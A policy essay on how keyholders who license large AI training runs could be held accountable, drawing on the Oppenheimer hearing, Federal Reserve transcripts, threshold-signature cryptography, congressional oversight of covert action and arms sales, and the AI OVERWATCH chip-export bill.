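Strauss became the commission's chairman in 1953. That December its general manager, Nichols, suspended Oppenheimer's access to secret information in a letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953). Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's links with Communists before and during the war. But Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and political grounds, discouraging other scientists from working on it, and sending the advisers' two annexes to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it.

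At a closed hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had made clear its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The commission's lawyer then read him the sentence containing the word "never", and he conceded that it opposed the whole programme, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The lawyer also produced a letter in which Glenn Seaborg, the adviser who had missed the meeting, wrote that he could not conclude the country should hold back. Oppenheimer had not mentioned this in the report.

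The hearing board accepted that Oppenheimer was loyal and kept secrets well. Time's *A Matter of Character* reported that two of its three members still voted against him, finding his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt". The Atomic Energy Commission then voted four to one to deny him clearance. In its majority opinion (1954), the commission said it had attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. But one of its six examples of his dishonesty was his failure to mention Seaborg's letter, which came from that debate.

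Smyth, who had also opposed the super in 1949, was the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer. Smyth (1954) wrote in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that he could not see what Oppenheimer would have gained by suppressing a letter and then leaving it in the files he handed over. He noted that Seaborg himself had raised no objection when the committee reviewed its advice in December 1949. Smyth left the commission a few months after his dissent.

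The signed annex alone does not explain what happened to Oppenheimer. Rabi had signed the more strongly worded annex, and by 1954 he was chairing the advisory committee. James Conant, who had drafted the majority's annex, was representing the United States in West Germany. Oppenheimer was more vulnerable because of his old associations, his admission that he had lied to a security officer in 1943, and Strauss's dislike of him. The record made it easier for powerful people to punish an adviser they already wanted to remove.

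That is a serious risk for keyholders. Anyone who signs or refuses hundreds of licences over several years will make some decisions that later look bad, and a hostile government could select those and describe them as a pattern. Physicists who protested against Oppenheimer's treatment feared that future advisers would say what was politically safe instead of what was technically right. Rabi told the hearing that if officials no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, they could simply stop consulting him. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript of the hearing, includes his testimony.

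Secrecy did not protect Oppenheimer, because the people who wanted to punish him could read the report. It only kept the public from reading it and perhaps defending him. It did not protect the witnesses at his hearing either. They had testified on the understanding that the hearing was confidential, but the commission published the transcript in June 1954. According to the Federation of American Scientists, two members of Congress objected that the hearing should have been public if the record was going to be.

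### What later readers could do with it

The government declassified almost all of the 1949 report in 1974. This allowed Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, to ask what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice. York had been the first director of Livermore, a laboratory set up largely to work on hydrogen bombs, so he was not an obvious ally of the bomb's opponents.

York assumed that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead whatever the United States did. The actual first large hydrogen explosions were in November 1952 for the United States and November 1955 for the Soviet Union. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet date stayed the same. The United States would have started a crash programme after a partly thermonuclear Soviet test in August 1953 and caught up between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, since it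 takes years to turn a prototype into an arsenal and the United States already had a large stock of atomic bombs. He thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come later, because Soviet scientists had learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed.

York's account of what would have happened can't be tested, and he may have underestimated the political harm of a Soviet lead. But he could judge the advisers' reasoning by what they wrote in 1949 instead of what they or their enemies remembered. He found, for example, that their report gave the bomb a better than even chance of success, so critics were wrong to accuse them of misrepresenting the technical prospects as poor.

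The memorandum also shows that Time's *A Matter of Energy* wrongly reported that Dean backed the crash programme in November 1949. In his signed statement, he asked for secret talks with Moscow first.

The hearing records also helped Oppenheimer's reputation, though long after his death in 1967. In 2014, the Department of Energy released the full transcript in 19 volumes. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* cites scholars who said the previously withheld testimony tends to exonerate him. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules in ways that made the proceeding unfair. She did not rule on whether he had been a security risk, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case.

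### What transcripts did to the Federal Reserve

Central banks provide better evidence than one adviser's fate of how committees usually behave when outsiders can read what they say. Their committees vote on the same question many times a year, and the Federal Reserve changed its disclosure rules suddenly. Its staff had recorded the interest rate committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, but most members believed nobody kept the recordings. In October 1993, under pressure from the House banking committee, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

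Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would lead to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tested this prediction on the transcripts of the 149 meetings he chaired between 1987 and 2006. It compared meetings before 1993, when members did not expect publication, with later ones, when they knew it would come. A computer program sorted the words into 40 topics to measure how broad a range of topics each member discussed and whose subjects the others took up.

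The economy also changed after 1993, so simply comparing the two periods could be misleading. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members, who had yet to establish a reputation, with experienced ones. Suppose that newer members asked ten questions a meeting before 1993 and six afterwards, while experienced members went from ten to nine. The estimated effect on newer members would be a fall of three questions, not four, because they would probably have asked one fewer anyway, as the experienced members did.

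The researchers found that publication led newer members to prepare more thoroughly and use more figures when they described the economy. But it also led them to join less in the debate and ask fewer questions. The researchers call the good effect discipline and the bad one conformity.

Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring influence, which they judged by whether other members took up a topic after someone had raised it. The members whose behaviour changed most became more influential, which suggests that discipline mattered more. This evidence is indirect, because a well-prepared speech can influence colleagues and still be wrong. The study does not show whether the committee set better interest rates.

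Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, measured disagreement more directly. They recorded whether each member voiced dissent during the discussion, and found that this changed after 1993. Their 2004 working paper reported less dissent on both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's hint about its next move. They also wrote in a VoxEU column that prepared statements had replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions.

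Formal votes would not have shown most of this. In a 2005 article, Meade counted how often members of the same committee disagreed with Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997. They disagreed about 30% of the time in discussion but in only 7.5% of their official votes, which the Federal Reserve had always published by name. Some members may have changed their minds during the debate, and others may have voted with the chairman to show a united front. In either case, a list of votes is a poor measure of how divided a committee was.

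Dissent by Federal Reserve governors virtually disappeared in the late 1990s, according to Lacker (2024), a former head of the Richmond Federal Reserve Bank. He also notes that no voting member dissented between September 2020 and June 2022, while outside economists were arguing fiercely about inflation. The decline in governors' dissent came several years after the decision on transcripts, so publication can't fully explain it. Members may also settle their differences in private calls before a meeting, in which case the transcript shows little disagreement and the public learns less than before.

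Keyholders could also settle their decision by telephone before they meet, especially if a threshold signature required them to agree on the exact text of a licence. The published record of the meeting might then contain only a reading of that decision.

### Why experts hide their doubts

Andrea Prat, one of the three researchers, explained in a 2005 article, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, why an expert might ignore good information when others are watching. Suppose 80% of proposed training runs are safe. Half the keyholders are able and always judge correctly, while the rest are weak and judge 60% of cases correctly. If everyone votes honestly, able keyholders refuse 20% of runs and weak ones refuse 44%, because they wrongly refuse many safe runs.

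An observer who sees only a refusal should therefore conclude that the keyholder is probably weak. A keyholder who refuses has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.44), or 31%, chance of being able, compared with 59% for one who approves. A keyholder who wants to look able has a reason to approve even after finding a real danger.

The problem goes away if observers later learn whether the run was safe, because they can then reward correct refusals. Prat concluded that publishing an expert's actions can do harm, while publishing their consequences usually helps. But only approved runs have consequences to publish, and this can also push keyholders the other way, towards refusing too often. Which pressure is stronger depends on whether people can trace a disaster back to the licence.

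In Hans Gersbach and Volker Hahn's 2008 model of experts who want another term, publishing each member's vote initially makes decisions worse, because less able members imitate the able ones. Later, publication helps because the government can see whom to reappoint. The early damage always outweighs the later benefit in the model. The result depends on reappointment, so a single long, non-renewable term would remove much of the reason to imitate.

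Secrecy can also distort votes. In a 2007 article, the economist Gilat Levy showed that members of a secret committee tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule favors. If a change needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often than they would in public. If approval takes 7 of 9 keyholders, secret voting could therefore make them refuse more often than the threshold alone would suggest.

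### The Bank of England and the European Central Bank

Britain and the euro area made opposite choices about names.

| | Votes by name | What explains the decision | Transcripts or full minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Yes, with the decision | Minutes on the same day | Transcripts of the decision meeting after 8 years |
| Federal Reserve | Yes, with the decision | Minutes after 3 weeks, without naming who said what | Transcripts after 5 years |
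| European Central Bank | No | Accounts after about 4 weeks, without names | Full minutes after 30 years |

The Bank of England's nine rate-setters answer individually for their votes, and a parliamentary committee can question each of them. Named votes haven't stopped them from disagreeing. In August 2005 they cut rates by five votes to four, with the governor, Mervyn King, on the losing side, and he kept his job. The Bank keeps part of the discussion private. Kevin Warsh, now the chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended in a 2014 review that the Bank publish transcripts of the meeting at which members decide, but not of their earlier deliberations. Members can therefore try out ideas before the meeting at which they defend a position.

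The European Central Bank has a stronger reason to keep individual votes secret. Most members of its Governing Council head a national central bank, and their government usually has a say in whether they get another term. They are supposed to vote in the interest of the euro area as a whole. If votes were public, a German or Italian governor who helped pass a decision unpopular at home might be denied another term. Gersbach and Hahn modelled this danger in a 2009 article and found that publishing votes can lead governors to follow national interests.

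The economist Willem Buiter criticized this secrecy in 1999, arguing that people cannot hold policymakers to account without knowing how each voted. Otmar Issing, then the bank's chief economist, answered that the council was collectively responsible and that attention to individual votes would encourage national pressure on its members. The national leaders in Forethought's nine-country plan would feel the same pressure, but this reason for secrecy would not apply to them because they would have no duty to ignore their own countries' interests.

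Secrecy rules also fail when a member wants their position known. The day after the European Central Bank announced new bond purchases in September 2019, Klaas Knot, the head of the Dutch central bank, publicly called the package disproportionate, so people knew where he stood without a voting record. An appointee who wants to please a president could publicize their position in the same way. At the Federal Reserve, Stephen Miran's named votes for lower rates let Donald Trump see that he was pushing for what Trump wanted.

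### How cheaply someone could buy a licence

The main argument for secret votes is that they guard against bribery and threats. A briber will not pay for a vote without proof that the keyholder delivered it, and open votes provide that proof. Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that such votes can cost very little.

Suppose a licence needs five of nine signatures, and each keyholder would lose the equivalent of 100 if a dangerous run went ahead. A briber offers each signer 1, or 101 if exactly five people sign, which would make every signature decisive.

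| Other keyholders who sign | Result of signing | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 101 − 100 = 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 − 100 = −99 | −100 |

Each keyholder gains 1 by signing, whatever the others do. All nine therefore sign, so no single signature is decisive and the briber never has to pay the larger sum. The briber pays 9 in total for a decision that causes a loss of 900 to the keyholders.

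A 7 of 9 threshold would cost the briber no more. The price rises to 909 only under a 9 of 9 rule, which makes every signature decisive. The calculation assumes keyholders care only about the result and trust the briber to pay. A keyholder who thinks signing is wrong would demand more, and one brave enough to report the offer would end the scheme.

If votes are secret, the briber can see only whether the chips received a licence. The cheapest plan is then to pay five keyholders 101 each if the licence is granted, for a total of 505. In this example, secrecy makes the corrupt licence about 56 times more expensive. Threats work in much the same way. A president who can see who refused can threaten those people alone, and may never have to carry out the threat.

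Secrecy gives keyholders little protection against a president who can dismiss them without cause, because he could replace all nine after a refusal. It helps more where the law requires cause, because he would have no evidence of how any one of them had voted. But it fails when the vote is unanimous, because the result reveals how everyone voted.

### What nobody can judge without a record

Most democracies let citizens vote in secret, without having to explain their choice of candidate to anyone, but make legislators vote in public. Legislators use power on behalf of other people, who need to know how it is used. Keyholders would be much more like legislators than ordinary voters.

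If votes were anonymous, a careless keyholder could hide among eight careful colleagues, and a government deciding whether to reappoint that person would know nothing about their work. It would also be harder to remove a keyholder for cause. One who approved every application from a friend's company might deserve dismissal for neglect of duty, but nobody could prove it without named signatures. Although secrecy would make votes harder to buy, it would also make it harder to convict a keyholder who had sold one.

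Courts need a different kind of record. A company that appeals against a refusal must be able to show that the keyholders misread the law or ignored evidence, so the judge needs their reasons but may not need their names. But if the company claims that a keyholder owned shares in a competitor, the judge has to know how that keyholder voted.

A record can also protect good officials. Smyth's name appeared beside his dissent and in the Atomic Energy Commission's announcement of the vote, so later readers know that he objected and why. If the four-to-one vote had been anonymous, his reputation would have been no better than his colleagues'. The hope of being proved right could be one of the few rewards for keyholders who refuse a popular but dangerous run.

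### What a signature can hide

In many organisations, secrecy depends on clerks who keep minutes locked away. With compute keys, part of the choice is built into the signature.

If each keyholder signs with a separate key, anyone who obtains the licence can see who approved it. An ordinary threshold signature, which combines contributions from the holders of one shared key, hides the approvers even from an investigator.

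Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo proposed a compromise in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022). Outsiders can check that enough people signed, but only a designated tracer with a secret key can find out which ones. In simplified form it works like this:

1. Each approving keyholder signs the licence in a way that identifies the signer.
2. A combiner collects the signatures and encrypts them so that only the tracer can read them.
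3. The combiner attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics which shows that the encrypted package contains enough valid signatures without revealing whose they are.
4. Anyone can check the proof. The tracer can decrypt the package later if there is a reason to.

| Method | Who can identify the approvers from the licence | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | Everyone who has it | Bribers and governments can check that a keyholder obeyed |
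| Ordinary threshold signature | Nobody | Investigators cannot trace a corrupt approval |
| Boneh and Komlo's scheme | The tracer | Whoever controls the tracer learns every approver's name |

A court would be a better tracer than the executive, which might use the key to look for disloyal keyholders. If the tracing key were split among several judges, one dishonest judge could not open the records alone. The combiner would also need monitoring, because it handles the signatures before it encrypts them. Checking the proof is also more complicated than checking a normal signature, which could be a problem for a design like Petrie's, where the checking circuit is repeated thousands of times across a chip.

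Even if outsiders can't see who signed, a keyholder might keep a copy of the signature or contribution and show it to a briber as proof of their vote. Researchers who study electronic elections call a system "receipt-free" if voters cannot prove how they voted even when they want to. Neither an ordinary threshold signature nor Boneh and Komlo's scheme guarantees this. To prevent such proof, keyholders might have to sign inside a sealed device that never releases their individual contributions, in a room where nobody else can watch the screen, and even then somebody could hand over the whole device.

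A harder problem is that all three methods record only approvals, and may not record all of those. When three keyholders block a licence under a 7 of 9 rule, they leave no valid signature to trace. If eight people support a run that needs five, the record may show only the first five to respond. A body that wanted a real voting record would have to collect a signed yes or no from every keyholder by a deadline, and keep those votes separate from the licence that goes to the chip.

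### Delayed names and immediate reasons

Publishing names years later is the usual compromise. The delay should be long enough that the government that appointed the members can no longer retaliate, but short enough that voters can still learn something useful. The hydrogen bomb report took 25 years to become public, which was too long to be useful to voters. The Federal Reserve's experience shows that people adjust their behaviour even when publication is five years away, so a delay can at best reduce conformity, not eliminate it.

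Delaying publication also doesn't protect officials from people who can read the record early. Oppenheimer's opponents used his advice against him after four years, while the public waited a quarter of a century to read it. A delay would protect keyholders from the government only if the government could not open the record early. The body could publish each set of votes immediately in encrypted form and give the decryption key to a court. Nobody could then alter or destroy the votes without leaving evidence, and officials who wanted to read a keyholder's votes would have to give a judge a reason.

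Reasons can be published much sooner if names are left out. The European Central Bank's accounts describe the arguments its council considered and roughly how much support they had. Keyholders could publish a similar account of each decision, with the vote total, the rule they applied and the objections of those who disagreed. An applicant could use this to correct a mistake or to appeal. To guard against omissions like Seaborg's missing letter, keyholders could also let every member check the summary and add a paragraph before publication. With only nine members, though, colleagues would often recognise the author of an anonymous objection.

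When a vote concerns secret military work, even the reasons for it might have to be published later, but the vote itself can be recorded publicly without revealing the technology. In 1949, the commissioners told Truman that the general principles of the hydrogen bomb were already so well known that public discussion would reveal no secrets.

The right delay before releasing votes depends on how long keyholders serve. With a single seven-year term, the court could release a keyholder's votes two years after the term ended, when the oldest would be nine years old. Because keyholders couldn't serve a second term, no president could use the votes to deny them one. A future government could still withhold a job, a contract or a security clearance from someone whose votes it disliked. If a keyholder faced a bribery charge before the votes were released, a judge could open only the relevant ones.

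## Legislative oversight of secret executive decisions: covert action and chip exports

When a decision about compute has to stay secret, the government can tell a few elected legislators about it in confidence. Since 1974, American presidents have had to do this for secret operations abroad. The legislators answer to voters, and the president cannot dismiss them. But the law only requires him to inform them, and they lack the power to refuse, which is the only power a keyholder has.

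### From informal trust to written findings

A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad, for example by arming rebels or paying a political party, while hiding the American government's role. For the first 25 years of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a handful of senior members of Congress oversaw such operations informally, and some preferred not to hear the details.

In December 1974, after newspapers revealed that the CIA had worked against Chile's elected government, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It barred the agency from spending money on a covert action unless the president personally found it important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees "in a timely fashion". A president could no longer let subordinates approve an operation and then deny knowing about it. In 1976 and 1977 the two houses each set up a permanent intelligence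 committee. A 1980 law limited the reports to those two committees but generally required them before an operation began.

In January 1986, Ronald Reagan got around the 1980 law by signing a finding that approved arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA's director not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales ten months later from the press. Justice Department lawyers argued that the president had almost unlimited discretion over what counted as timely notice.

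Congress tightened the rules in 1991, and they now work like this:

1. The president signs a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he can approve it orally, but someone must write it down within 48 hours. A finding cannot cover past actions or authorize a breach of American law.
2. He reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins.
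3. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. They are known as the Gang of Eight.
4. If he gives no advance notice at all, he must report "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

Since 2010, a president who tells only the eight must also give the other committee members a general description of the finding and reconsider the restriction after 180 days. But the law expressly provides that an operation does not need the committees' approval. In keyholder terms, the threshold is 1 of 1, because the president alone can authorize the operation.

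### A letter in a sealed envelope

On 17 July 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney briefed a few legislators on a secret programme in which the National Security Agency collected Americans' international communications without warrants. The legislators included Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He wrote to Cheney by hand that day because he could not show the letter to a typist.

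Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that the programme raised "profound oversight issues". He was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting anyone who was, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms so that he could later prove he had objected.

The letter did not change the programme. The *New York Times* revealed the surveillance in December 2005, and Rockefeller released his copy of the letter three days later. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Rockefeller had never raised such concerns in their meetings, and that a senator has considerable power over the executive and should not pretend to be helpless.

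Roberts had a point. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Rockefeller could have done something similar, but he would have risked discipline by the Senate, the loss of his committee's access to secrets and, if the programme was as valuable as its defenders said, damage to national security. Faced with such risks, an overseer who can only stay silent or disclose everything will nearly always stay silent.

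The administration may also have been wrong to restrict the briefing. In a January 2006 memorandum, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Gang of Eight rule applies to covert action, whereas this programme collected intelligence, so the full committees seemed entitled to hear about it. The legislators who were briefed might have made that objection in 2003, but they could not consult a lawyer.

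A stronger check came from inside the executive. The president had to reauthorize the surveillance every few weeks, and the attorney general certified that it was legal. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify it, and George W. Bush went ahead with the White House counsel's signature instead. Bush changed the programme only after Comey, the director of the FBI and other senior officials prepared to resign. The paper process let Bush substitute his own lawyer's signature, but a chip that checked for a particular key would have rejected it.

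### Who was told in 2025 and 2026

Recent presidents have also been able to avoid the covert action rules by using the armed forces openly. The statute exempts traditional military activities and law enforcement. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 instead requires a report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities.

Before American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the White House told the Republican leaders of both houses. It gave Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, a short call with few details. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees found out after the strikes. The Gang of Eight arrangement depends on telling leaders of both parties, but in effect only the Republicans had received notice.

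In October 2025, Donald Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorized the CIA to act in Venezuela. Such an action would need a presidential finding and a report to the congressional intelligence committees. But committee members may not discuss a finding publicly, so outsiders could not tell whether he had properly informed the committees.

American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that telling Congress first would have endangered the mission, and Trump said that Congress leaks. The administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation with military support. Overseers who receive notice still depend on the executive to tell the truth, and some senators complained that officials had assured them weeks before the raid that the government was not seeking regime change in Venezuela.

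Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Rubio did call the eight leaders and reached seven, according to the White House. Both houses later voted down resolutions to stop the campaign. In these cases, whether the leaders were told in advance made no visible difference to what the president did.

### Does telling Congress restrain a president?

The best evidence that a legislature can check secret executive decisions comes from Angola. In 1975, Gerald Ford reported to Congress, as the Hughes-Ryan Amendment required, a covert programme to arm two factions in Angola's civil war. By December the press had the story and the programme needed more money. The Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the funds, the House followed in January, and Ford reluctantly signed the defence budget that contained the ban.

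Committees have also had some success in private. In 2004, *Time* reported that the Bush administration had scaled back a plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, objected. In 2013 the two intelligence committees held up a CIA plan to arm Syrian rebels for several weeks by limiting its funding. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, wrote in 1987 that the agency was "involuntarily poised nearly equidistant between the executive and legislative branches", which he thought made it more careful. Officials may also drop a foolish plan because they would have to describe it to a committee, and nobody outside would hear of it.

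The critics can cite many failures. The CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours in 1984 and told the Senate committee about the mines in a single sentence of a long briefing. Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican chairman, missed the sentence and later wrote the agency's director a furious letter. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress itself is largely to blame for weak oversight. Voters rarely reward members for studying intelligence, term limits force members off the House committee once they have learned the subject, and other committees control most of the money.

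The public record undercounts both the successes and the failures of oversight, because it leaves out plans that officials abandoned to avoid an argument and abuses that no one has discovered. In the known successes, Angola and Syria, the operation needed money that Congress had not yet released, so the objectors could stop it by doing nothing. Rockefeller, by contrast, objected to a programme that was already running and did not need his vote.

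So the default outcome matters more than the right to be told. If keyholders inform a committee about a compute licence but the chips run unless Congress acts, the committee is in Rockefeller's position, informed but unable to stop the decision on its own. It has more power if the chips stay off until Congress acts, like the senators who cut off funding for covert action in Angola.

### Why Congress needs a law to say no

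Congress used to have a much easier way to block executive decisions. From the 1930s it wrote legislative vetoes into statutes, which were clauses that let one or both houses overrule an official without the president's signature.

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed an American student visa, but an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. Immigration law allowed either house of Congress to reverse such decisions. In December 1975 the House reversed this one and five others without a debate or a recorded vote, and Chadha sued.

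In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Chadha because the House had changed his legal rights by itself. Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a law, which the president may veto.

Justice Byron White dissented, objecting that the ruling undermined clauses in nearly 200 statutes. He argued that modern government requires Congress to hand broad powers to officials, and that the legislative veto let Congress keep some control over how officials used them. Without the veto, he said, Congress had to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving its power away.

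Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators with everyone present. A president can therefore keep a decision in force with the support of 34 senators, even if every other member of Congress wants to reverse it. The 17 smallest states, which elect 34 senators, have about 7% of the American population.

The veto matters less when Congress attaches its demands to a bill the president needs. Ford signed the Angola ban because it was part of the defence budget. In January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence act because members of both parties wanted it to pass.

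### Fifty years of reviewing arms sales

The 1976 Arms Export Control Act gave Congress a legislative veto over large weapons sales to foreign governments. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced it with a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. He must usually give Congress 30 days' notice of a sale, or 15 for close allies, but can skip the wait by declaring an emergency.

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales and that none has blocked a sale. The closest attempt came in 1986, when both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed them all.

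Congress achieves more than the number of blocked sales suggests, though. Reagan saved the Saudi sale partly by removing the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from it. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that the real oversight happens before the formal notice. The department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before the notice, and their staff ask for classified briefings. The chair or senior opposition member of each committee can then place a "hold", and the department generally won't send the notice until it has settled the objection.

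With two committees involved, four people can each hold up a sale. This works like a 4 of 4 threshold, but it is a custom that no law backs. Both branches have reasons to respect it, because the executive avoids public quarrels with its allies' critics and Congress avoids hundreds of votes. But in February 2025 the administration ignored a hold and sent formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Congress could respond only with a resolution of disapproval, and it had never succeeded in blocking a sale that way.

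### The AI Overwatch Act

In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. His adviser David Sacks argued that the United States would keep more influence if Chinese AI ran on American chips than if China had to develop its own. Later that month Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to give Congress a say in such sales. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) compares the chips to weapons and argues that Congress should review any technology that shifts military power.

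The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to send two committees each application to export advanced chips to China or another listed country, at least 30 days before approving it. The department would have to name the buyer and the number of chips, and certify that it could prevent military use, that American customers would still get enough chips, and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in total computing power. It could not avoid this process by issuing a general licence for all buyers. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the export within those 30 days, the department could not issue the licence.

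That timetable is very tight. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, which can mean twelve calendar days. If he took all twelve, Congress would have to pass the resolution within about two and a half weeks to leave time for the override votes. The bill therefore included rules from the 1976 arms law that let supporters force a vote in the Senate, where a minority can otherwise delay a vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate. Congress could still pass an ordinary law after the deadline, but by then the chips might have left the country.

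The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 to approve an amended version. The new version added a category of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, for which the department would have to refuse every licence. Sacks agreed publicly with a post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Mast replied that he was supporting Trump's existing limits on the most advanced chips. Khawam thinks the critics have a weak constitutional case. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power to them.

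Later versions differed in how far they went beyond notice. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) with others in April. It required the reports and the 30-day wait but had no procedure for blocking a sale. In June, Mast proposed adding the bill to the annual defence act. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the joint resolution but dropped the special voting rules from that clause.

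| Version | Wait before a licence | How Congress could block it | Special rules to force a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days | Joint resolution | Yes |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | No procedure beyond ordinary legislation | No |
| House amendment, June 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Joint resolution | Not in the clause on resolutions |

The House amendment extends the department's waiting period to 60 days in summer, because members are often away, but its clause on joint resolutions still covers only those enacted in the first 30. A later resolution would bind the department anyway because it would be a law, so the mistake would do little harm, though it suggests that the drafters thought more about the waiting period than about the veto.

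In July, Senator Jim Banks' office announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the Senate's version of the defence act would include the measure, and presented the measure as writing Trump's own restrictions into law. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists the provisions, which by then included an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced chips.

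On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include the measure in the final defence act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the measure would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. By 5 December Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it. Until Congress publishes the text, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it guarantees a vote within the 30 days. Without that guarantee, the power to block licences would be weak.

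The bill's history also shows that legislators can be lobbied like any other keyholder. A similar measure passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators removed it from that year's defence act after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Faisal reports that Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million on lobbying against him. Just before the House committee's vote in January, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the new bill within two days in very similar words, and two of them made the same typing error. Nobody has established who organized the campaign.

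Congress can also pressure officials without passing a law. On the day Scott gave his approval, his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in case he refused to appear on 17 December. A subpoena doesn't need the president's signature. It can reveal facts and embarrass officials, but usually only after they have made the decision.

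### Telling Congress about compute licences

If an official who answers to the president signs compute licences, Congress could ask for notice before or after each approval of the largest training runs. Or it could require a legislative key, so that no licence for these runs was valid until Congress had approved it too. Congress has already considered a legislative key for chip exports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) would bar anyone from sending an advanced AI chip to China unless the Commerce Secretary approved and Congress enacted a joint resolution in favour.

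| | Notice after approval | Notice before approval | Legislative key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No delay | A fixed wait, such as 30 days | Weeks or months, with no guaranteed end |
| Secrecy | A few members need the details | A few members, but all of Congress if it is to vote | Every member needs at least an outline |
| If Congress does nothing | The run continues | The run starts after the wait | The run never starts |
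| Votes needed to stop it over the president's objection | Two-thirds of both houses | Two-thirds of both houses | A majority of either house |
| Constitutional risk | Low | Low | Low if approval takes a law, high if a committee or its members hold the key |

*Notice after approval* would be somewhat more useful for compute than for weapons, because a buyer keeps the weapons but chips need a new licence every few days or weeks. Legislators who heard about a bad decision late could still press the official not to renew the licence, though they could do nothing about a run that had already finished.

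Notice before approval adds little delay when a company plans a run months ahead, because it can apply while it is still building the data centre. In *Chadha*, the Court accepted that Congress may require officials to report a decision and then wait. But if a committee could extend the wait at will, a company could object that the committee was blocking its licence without Congress passing a law.

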